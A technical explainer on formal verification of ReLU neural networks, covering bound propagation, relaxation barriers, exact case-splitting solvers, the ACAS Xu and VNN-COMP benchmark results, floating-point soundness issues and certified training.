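Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so y = 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and ReLU(2x) in [0, 2], which gives [-2, 2] for y. But y could equal 2 only if ReLU(x) were 1, which requires x = 1, and ReLU(2x) were 0, which requires x ≤ 0. The method allows this impossible combination because it computes a separate range for each ReLU and ignores that both depend on the same x.

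The same thing happens when a tool bounds two scores separately and subtracts them. Suppose the score for "seven" is a + 1 and the score for "one" is a, where a is a hidden value between 0 and 10. The separate ranges are [1, 11] and [0, 10]. Subtracting them gives a lower bound of -9 on the lead of "seven" over "one", although that lead is always 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the last linear layer and bounding the lead directly. The bounds still loosen through the earlier layers, and by the end they are often too loose to be useful unless the network was trained to keep them tight.

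### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear formulas instead of two fixed numbers, so the input x stays in the calculation until the end. A linear layer needs no approximation, and the only difficulty is a ReLU whose input h may be positive or negative.

Suppose a tool has shown that h lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply h, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, researchers call the ReLU unstable, and the tool encloses it between two lines:

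αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line connects the points on the ReLU's graph at h = l and h = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid because αh is at most h when h is positive and at most 0 when h is negative.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of this kind called CROWN. DeepPoly, a closely related method, stores each neuron's lowest and highest values, along with two linear expressions for it in terms of other neurons (*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, 2025).

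Both methods compute bounds by backward substitution. To find an upper bound on y, the tool writes y in terms of the last layer of ReLUs. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then writes the result in terms of the layer before, adds up the coefficients, and repeats the replacement according to their new signs. For a lower bound the choice of lines is reversed. In the end only the inputs remain, in a formula A·x + b that lies above the network's output on the whole perturbation set. If each pixel can move by up to ε from the original image x₀, the largest value of this formula is

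A·x₀ + b + ε·Σ|Aᵢ|

This is the same calculation as in the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full ε in its worst direction. That attack applies the calculation to a local approximation of the network, while the linear formula here is a proven upper bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for other measures of distance.

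In the example, the upper lines are ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(2x) ≤ x + 1. Let p and q be the slopes of the two lower lines, so that ReLU(x) ≥ px and ReLU(2x) ≥ 2qx. Substitution gives

(2p − 1)x − 1 ≤ y ≤ (1 − 2q)x + 1

If p and q are each 0 or 1, the coefficient of x is 1 or -1 on both sides, and y lies in [-2, 2], which is no better than the interval result. If both slopes are 0.5, x cancels out and y lies in [-1, 1].

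The losses now differ from those of the interval method. With q = 0, the upper bound is worst at x = 1. The tool uses the correct value of 1 for ReLU(x), but its lower line puts ReLU(2x) at 0 instead of 2 because a flat line doesn't depend on x. With q = 1, the worst point is x = -1, where the lower line allows ReLU(2x) to be -2, which is impossible for a ReLU. When both lines have a slope of 0.5, the effects of x cancel. At x = 0, however, the upper line still allows ReLU(x) to be 0.5 while the lower line puts ReLU(2x) at 0. The lines still don't capture the fact that ReLU(2x) is always exactly twice ReLU(x).

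CROWN sets the lower slope to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and otherwise to 0. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU at each neuron, but it does not always minimise the error in the output. In the example, CROWN uses slopes of 1 and gets the bounds [-2, 2], whereas an older method, Fast-Lin, gets [-1, 1] because it gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

CROWN did better on real networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, it increased the average provable ε from Fast-Lin's 0.00134 to 0.00169, a gain of 26%. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even 0.00169 is less than half of one grey level (1/255). The guarantee also rules out only one randomly chosen wrong class per image, not all nine.

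The tool needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines, so it first runs the substitution for each hidden neuron as if that neuron were an output. The time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, but a network with more than 10,000 neurons still took only about a minute on one processor core. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), backward substitution takes up most of the time in DeepPoly, but a graphics processor can handle all the neurons in a layer in parallel. Because l and u change with ε, a tool has to repeat the whole calculation for different values of ε to find the largest one it can prove.

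### Optimising the slopes

Since every lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a tool can search for the slopes that give the tightest bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method now known as α-CROWN. It runs projected gradient descent on the slopes instead of the pixels, so that each slope stays between 0 and 1.

In the example, the lower bound on y is −1 − |2p − 1|. CROWN's choice of p = 1 gives −2. Reducing p to 0.8 raises the bound to −1.6, and reducing it to 0.5 raises the bound to −1, the highest it can go. Changing q similarly lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1.

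A poor search does much less harm here than in an attack, because a search that stops too early still gives a valid bound, though a looser one than necessary.

The slopes in early layers also affect l and u for the ReLUs in later layers. Better slopes narrow these ranges, which brings the later lines closer together. This gives α-CROWN an advantage over linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and needs l and u to be fixed in advance. In a test by Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN soon produced a tighter bound than a linear program that used the initial ranges. They reported that each α-CROWN bound took one or two orders of magnitude less time to compute than solving a linear program.

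### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, investigated how much a better choice of lines could ever achieve. A tool does not have to choose a single lower line. It can require the output a of an unstable ReLU to satisfy three inequalities at once:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, and a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

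Together they form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, where convex means that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A linear program can find the smallest lead consistent with all the triangles and all the linear layers. No method that encloses each ReLU separately, as a function of the single number h, can give a tighter bound. This limit applies to interval bound propagation, CROWN, DeepPoly and α-CROWN. Salman and colleagues also proved that it applies to a family of methods that work on the dual problem, an equivalent form of the optimisation.

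Salman and colleagues then computed this best possible result by solving linear programs for the lowest and highest value of every hidden neuron, and another for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some results for digit-classification networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with the reported error rates converted to accuracies. The exact solver is a much slower program that splits each problem into cases, and it was limited to one hour per problem.

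| Training | ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy, exact solver | Certified accuracy, best triangle relaxation | Certified accuracy, fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| With provable bounds in the loss | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

For the adversarially trained network, that computation raised certified accuracy by about ten percentage points. The exact solver proved a further 27% of the test images safe, so most of the best relaxation's failures to certify an image were due to the relaxation, not the network. The gap is under three points for the network trained with provable bounds, so the barrier matters much less when training uses the bounds.

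In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues compared the largest ε they could prove safe with the smallest ε at which PGD found an adversarial example. The PGD value was 1.5 to 5 times the proven value for ordinary and adversarially trained digit networks, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. They used only ten images from each dataset, and PGD may have missed closer adversarial examples, so these ratios are only a rough guide to how loose the bounds are.

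The example with two ReLUs shows why the gap persists. At x = 0, both ReLUs output 0, but the triangle for ReLU(x) also allows 0.5. The triangle for ReLU(2x) allows 0, so the linear program allows y = 1. Neither triangle can be made smaller without becoming non-convex or excluding real outputs. The tightest possible bounds are therefore [-1, 1], which slopes of 0.5 already give. In a larger network, every unstable ReLU can add an error of this kind, and errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next.

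### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies to tools that treat a ReLU as a function of one number, the weighted sum that enters it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but overcomes the barrier by considering all the inputs to that sum.

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with each input between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, since the sum is 0. But this point is a corner of the square of possible inputs, so it does not lie between any two other points of the square. The smallest convex region containing the function's graph over both inputs therefore allows only the true output, 0, at that point. With more inputs, the improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to their number.

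Describing this region can take exponentially many inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to quickly find the one that a given point violates most. Even their fast method, which uses backward substitution, proved more than the best triangle relaxation. But this approach does not help with 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), because each ReLU there has only one input.

To prove that y is exactly 0 in that example, a tool needs a constraint that involves both ReLUs. Every pair of outputs they can produce satisfies ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x), and so does every point in the smallest convex region containing those pairs. Relaxing the two neurons jointly to this region would therefore give the proof. The kPoly method relaxes small groups of neurons jointly, though it takes more computation than fast bound propagation.

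Semidefinite relaxation, which already existed when Salman and colleagues described the barrier, also relates neurons in the same layer. It expresses each ReLU with quadratic constraints, including a² = ah, where h is the ReLU's input and a is its output, and relaxes the products of neurons in those constraints. The triangle relaxation can still be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

Another option is to add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that hold for every real state of the network but exclude some of the impossible states that the triangles allow. In the example, adding 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) ≤ 0 would lower the upper bound from 1 to 0. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. It combines them with linear bounds whose slopes are optimised and with a search that splits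 unstable ReLUs into their positive and negative cases.

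## Proving a property exactly by splitting cases

Methods that enclose each ReLU separately can show only that y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) lies between -1 and 1, although y is always 0. Splitting the problem at x = 0 proves the exact value. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs return their inputs, so y = 2x − 2x = 0. If x is negative, both return 0, so y = 0 − 0 = 0. These cases cover every input, so the upper and lower bounds on y are both 0.

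The same method works on any ReLU network. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is a linear function. The inputs that produce a given pattern of signs form a region with flat sides, because each sign is a linear inequality. The network is therefore made of linear pieces joined at their edges. Within one piece, a linear program can determine whether any allowed change to an image makes "one" score at least as high as "seven", and standard software solves it quickly. The number of pieces is finite, so a tool that checks all of them is complete.

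Splitting cases is hard because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ sign patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Many patterns are impossible, such as one where x is positive and 2x is negative, and a ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the perturbation set needs no split. Exact tools differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of the patterns.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

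A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the clause "x₁ or not x₂". The clause fails only when x₁ is false and x₂ is true, and the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other three. For a longer clause, start from 1, subtract x for every plain variable and 1 − x for every negated one, and apply a ReLU to the result. The unit is again positive only when the clause fails.

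A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three terms each, and the puzzle is to find values that satisfy all of them. If the network's first output is

y₁ = 1 − (sum of all the clause units)

then y₁ reaches 1 only when no clause fails. But the inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to ½ would make all the clause units 0, even for a formula that nobody can satisfy. A second output has to rule out such inputs. One way to build it is to add up, over all variables,

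ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 then exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark this way. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. Verification is therefore NP-hard, meaning that a tool that quickly settled every question about every ReLU network could also quickly solve every 3-SAT formula, and with them a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, so the search for counterexamples is also NP-complete.

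This result concerns the worst case and does not predict how long a particular network will take to verify. The benchmark has 100 formulas, half of them satisfiable, with between 2 and 100 variables. In 2026, four tools solved all 100.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties exactly for networks with 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had only handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, starts with values that may break some of the constraints, and repairs one violation at a time.

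Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the program must determine whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0, so y is too small and the program raises it to 0.5. Now y is larger than the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so the program raises the first output to 0.5. This output no longer matches its ReLU's input, which is still 0, so the program raises the input to 0.5 and then x as well. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, so its output of 0 is correct. All the constraints now hold, and the program has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting any ReLU into cases.

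Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible ranges of other variables, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs determined the signs of all the others. When the program reaches a contradiction, it identifies the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, the program can drop the sixth, seventh and eighth at once.

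### Mixed-integer programming

Another approach leaves the choice of cases to a general-purpose solver. For an unstable ReLU with input h between l and u and output a, the encoding adds a variable z that must be either 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ h, a ≤ u·z, and a ≤ h − l·(1 − z)

These constraints force a to equal h when z is 1 and to equal 0 when z is 0. If z could take any value between 0 and 1, they would allow exactly the triangle that limits the fast methods. The solver starts from this triangle relaxation and fixes the z variables one after another until no gap remains. Tighter bounds l and u make the triangles smaller, which saves a lot of work here too.

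Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and with four general-purpose logic solvers on eight simple questions about aircraft networks. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and was still running on the other five after four hours. Katz and colleagues found from its logs that it was fast when it did not have to split and timed out whenever it did. Two of the logic solvers answered two questions each, and the other two answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. However, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, after computing tight ranges with α-CROWN.

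### Branch and bound

Most of the leading tools now use branch and bound, which splits cases but relies on fast bounds to settle them. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The tool starts with a queue containing only the original problem. It repeatedly takes a subproblem from the queue and computes a lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive, such as the lead of "seven" over "one". If the bound is positive, the subproblem is finished. Otherwise the tool picks an unstable ReLU and adds two subproblems to the queue, one where the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. If the queue empties, the property holds. If the signs of all the ReLUs are fixed and the bound is still negative, the property fails.

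A fast bound can waste much of the benefit of a split. Suppose a tool is working on the case x ≥ 0 of the two-ReLU example. It has replaced ReLU(x) with x, but it still computes its bound over the whole range from -1 to 1. The upper line for the second ReLU is ReLU(2x) ≤ x + 1, so

y ≥ 2x − (x + 1) = x − 1

The lowest value of this formula is -2, at x = -1, a point that does not even belong to the case. The β-CROWN method builds the condition into the formula. For any β ≥ 0, the product βx cannot be negative when x ≥ 0, so subtracting it gives another valid bound:

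y ≥ x − 1 − βx

With β = 1, x cancels out and the bound improves to -1. The tool adjusts β by gradient steps, as it does the slopes α, and can do so for many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor. The condition x ≥ 0 also means 2x ≥ 0. Once the tool uses this to fix the second ReLU, the bound becomes 0.

The search usually ends long before it has tried every pattern. For five networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems. They also found that in rare cases a split makes α,β-CROWN's bound worse, because the tool searches for new slopes each time and may find poorer ones. On the worst of the five networks, this happened in 3.4% of splits. Since bounds nearly always improve with depth, their method fixes several ReLUs at once and skips the subproblems in between, which cut average time by 17% to 30%.

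A tool can split the input region instead of the ReLUs by halving the range of one input at a time. This works well when a network has a handful of inputs, but it is impractical for images with thousands of pixels.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. Developers had first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

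Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties to prove. One requires the network to advise a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved the threshold property for 41 networks, taking about four and a half days and 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the other four. A different property took 50 hours on a single network.

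A third property says that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 networks. The counterexamples were real, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so the specification was too strict.

The same properties now make up 186 problems in the annual competition for verification tools, with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. These included a property that Reluplex never settled. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems, which are apparently the threshold property on the 45 networks. Some of this speed comes from graphics processors, but better algorithms must account for a good part of it.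 ACAS Xu is still a favourable case because its networks are small and have few inputs.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

Each problem in the competition, VNN-COMP, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a timeout or "unknown" earns none. An incorrect result loses 150 points, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 93.75% of the time. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark gets 0, which limits how much even a very unreliable tool can lose.

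The table shows the results for the 2026 main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. It covers the top five tools and the others that also competed in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools that year.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Problems solved | Incorrect results |
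|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | new | 2 | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

The totals for the two years are not comparable, because the main track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025 and every score depends on the best tool that year. The ranks are a little more informative. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, and 86 of its 94 incorrect results came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, where it scored 0. If it had timed out on those problems instead, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

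Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It mostly combines known techniques, including optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Surprisingly, it came within 3% of a tool built on a long series of research papers and beat every other established tool. Bak helps organise the competition, as do people behind several other entries, but the result files are public. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect result for Vibecheck, which is reassuring for a program largely written by an AI model, though the competition catches only some errors.

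Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives only a rough idea of how much splitting adds overall. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither gives a proof. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple returned results on fewer benchmarks and the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that CROWN could solve on its own.

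### What the tools proved about the largest network

The networks in the competition range from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. On VGG16, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties and Vibecheck proved 16. VGG16 is far larger than an ACAS Xu network, which has 13,000 parameters, but each property covered only one photograph and allowed changes to between a single pixel and all 150,528 input values. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per property. Eighteen proofs are far too few to give a useful certified accuracy.

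The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. The number of ReLUs that can change sign within the perturbation set matters more. If only one pixel can change, most ReLUs may be stable even in a very large network. By contrast, no tool proved any property of three traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters. These networks round many of their internal values to plus or minus one, which makes them hard to bound. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and the remaining nine are unsettled. On two CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, the same tool solved 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each.

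### How far to trust a tool's answer

Exact methods are sound and complete in theory, but the programs that implement them have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result in the main track. A new tool called Agate returned the most, with 955. Its developer reported a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid, which probably explains most of these errors. Invalid counterexamples are fairly harmless, because anyone can detect them by running the network on them. A false proof is more dangerous, and in most cases the competition can detect one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

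SobolBox shows how weak this check can be. It samples inputs, uses an optimiser to search for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if the values it finds stay within the specification. These answers are not proofs, and the tool's own developer calls them unsound. The competition nevertheless accepted 204 of them, and only two of the tool's results were incorrect.

Another case involves two small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so other tools were unlikely to find a counterexample to ACT's claims, and ACT received full marks. ACT may be better on transformers, but it also returned seven incorrect results on a benchmark of 72 problems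 about shifted digit images, so its 200 claims need an independent check.

Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in NNV. Exact analysis takes exponentially longer as the number of unstable activations grows, so on large networks their tool can switch to sampling, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to catch false proofs. Its two networks have hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find, so they expose tools that treat a failed search as a proof. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 of the 60 problems and proved 14 properties. Its answer to the remaining problem was its only incorrect result in the main track, and without that error it would have placed first on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and made no errors, while NeuralSAT made eight errors. SuperSimple, which can find counterexamples only with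 PGD, found none.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a tool without bugs may prove a property of a network with exact arithmetic rather than of the deployed network, because its proof usually ignores rounding. Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.06 apart near one million. In this format, adding 1,000,000 to 0.01 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0 instead of 0.01.

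Verification tools also round numbers. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues said that this increased their confidence but did not guarantee soundness.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a certificate proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs in floating point. Murray studied a tool that uses Lipschitz constants rather than case splitting, computes in exact fractions, and has formally verified code. On ordinary networks he found false certificates only for tiny perturbations, of at most about two millionths. At the usual values of ε his search found none. He then altered a digit network by adding a million to every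 neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, so the tool still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but for 24 of the certified images Murray found an allowed perturbation that changed the network's answer. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

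A Lipschitz bound usually leaves some slack that can absorb small rounding errors, but a complete tool leaves none, and other researchers had already found false certificates from such tools. The practical risk seems small for a network trained in good faith, but it is serious when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. Murray computes a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs and requires that much extra margin. His tool rejects every certificate he had refuted, and it rejects few valid ones except on CIFAR-10.

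The competition organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by up to a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. A counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. They check every counterexample in one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, and accept that borderline cases might come out differently in another version.

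### Proofs that another program can check

A claim that no counterexample exists would be easier to trust if the verification tool also output its case splits and a reason why each final case is impossible. For example, to prove that y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) never reaches 0.5, the tool would list two cases. If x ≥ 0, then y = 2x − 2x = 0, and if x ≤ 0, then y = 0 − 0 = 0. Both contradict y ≥ 0.5. For a larger network, the tool would give a multiplier for each linear constraint in a case, chosen so that the weighted constraints add up to an obvious contradiction such as 0 ≥ 0.5.

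The checking program only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and do the multiplications and additions. Because it doesn't have to search, it can be short and use exact fractions. Nobody would then need to trust the large and fast-changing program that found the proof, which matters more as AI models write more of these programs. Ladner and colleagues note a growing body of research on such proofs and describe making them compulsory as a longer-term goal for the competition.

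The proofs may be very long, since one ACAS Xu property took 1.5 million splits. They would also normally be proofs about real numbers. A checker that ignores rounding would accept a proof for each of the 24 images that Murray refuted, because the altered network is robust there in exact arithmetic.

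## Training networks so that their robustness can be proved

How long it takes to prove a network robust depends on the network as well as on the tool. Interval bounds cannot prove that y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) is always 0, but they can prove it for a network whose weights are all 0, which computes the same function and is therefore equally robust. A network can be robust and still have no proof that is practical to compute, because its weights produce the right answer through large effects that cancel.

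Adversarial training does little to prevent this. Salman and colleagues found a wide gap between robust and certified accuracy on digits, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that the gap is wider for photographs. One adversarially trained ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 57.70% for changes of up to 4/255. The best certified accuracy at the time was 9.54%, for changes of only up to 1/255 and on downscaled photographs. Certified training is meant to close this gap by making provability part of the training objective.

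### Putting the bound into the loss

Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss by the loss at the point PGD finds, L_adv, which can only be too low. Certified training uses a number that can only be too high. The program computes a lower bound on the lead of the correct class over each other class, and then calculates the cross-entropy as if these bounds were the real leads. This gives the verified loss, L_ver, and

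L_adv ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_ver

With two classes, the cross-entropy for a lead of m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the worst point that PGD finds still has a lead of 2, while the computed bound guarantees only a lead of at least -1. Then L_adv is 0.13 and L_ver is 1.31, and the true worst-case loss lies between them. If training raises the guaranteed lead above 0, L_ver falls below ln 2, or 0.69, and the network is provably robust on that image.

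Gowal and colleagues computed the guaranteed leads with interval bound propagation. Backpropagation works through this calculation as it does through the network itself, and gives the optimiser the effect of each weight on the bound. Large weights widen the intervals whatever their sign, so the optimiser can lower L_ver by shrinking weights whose effects would otherwise have cancelled.

Training is unstable if it starts at the full ε. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε from 0 to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Over the same period, they shifted weight from the ordinary loss to the verified loss. Later researchers shortened the schedule with better starting weights and an additional penalty.

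Interval-trained networks are easy to certify but not very accurate. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the best one that De Palma and colleagues list classified 68.06% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 56.18%.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

De Palma and colleagues got better results with a method called MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of the two losses:

L = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver

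This is adversarial training when α is 0 and interval training when α is 1. In the two-class example, the mixed loss is 0.14 for α = 0.01 and 0.72 for α = 0.5. The mixed loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove robustness, and a complete verification tool has to prove it after training. The weight α controls how much clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) training gives up to make those proofs easier. With a stronger tool, a smaller α is enough.

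Clean accuracy fell steadily as De Palma and colleagues raised α. On CIFAR-10, the α that best balanced clean and certified accuracy was between 0.001 and 0.01 for ε = 2/255, but around 0.5 for 8/255, where splitting cases is less effective. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, both much higher than with interval training. At 8/255 it reached 53.35% and 35.44%, compared with 48.94% and 34.97% for interval training, so nearly all of the gain was in clean accuracy.

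These figures may slightly overstate performance, because the team tuned on the test images, as is customary in this field. Kaulen and colleagues object to the custom of reporting a single setting for each method, because one team may favour clean accuracy and another certified accuracy, which makes their results a poor basis for comparing methods. They searched each method's settings automatically and compared the full range of trade-offs it could reach between the two accuracies. Most methods did better than their inventors had reported, and recent progress looked much smaller, especially at larger ε. MTL-IBP tended to give the highest certified accuracy. SABR, which computes intervals only over a small box around an adversarial example, tended to do better when clean accuracy had priority.

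### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

The best methods still rely on intervals, which is odd because intervals are the loosest of the common bounds. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They first measured each bound's tightness by how much they could prove with it about an ordinarily trained digit network over a range of ε. They then trained new networks with each bound and certified them with the same bound, at ε = 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

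| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified, digits | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hBox method uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs, and CROWN-IBP (R) uses them for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

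Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound could never do worse than a looser one. The best weights for the looser bound would still be available, and the tighter bound would prove at least as much about them. The problem must therefore lie in how gradient descent behaves with the bounds, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes.

One problem is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Take the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between -1 and 1 and w is a parameter close to 0. The lowest possible output is 1. If w is just below 0, CROWN uses the flat lower line and correctly gets 1. If w is just above 0, it uses the line with slope 1 and gets a lower bound of w, which is almost 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this drop, so an optimiser can cross it and fail to get back. Interval bounds give 1 on both sides.

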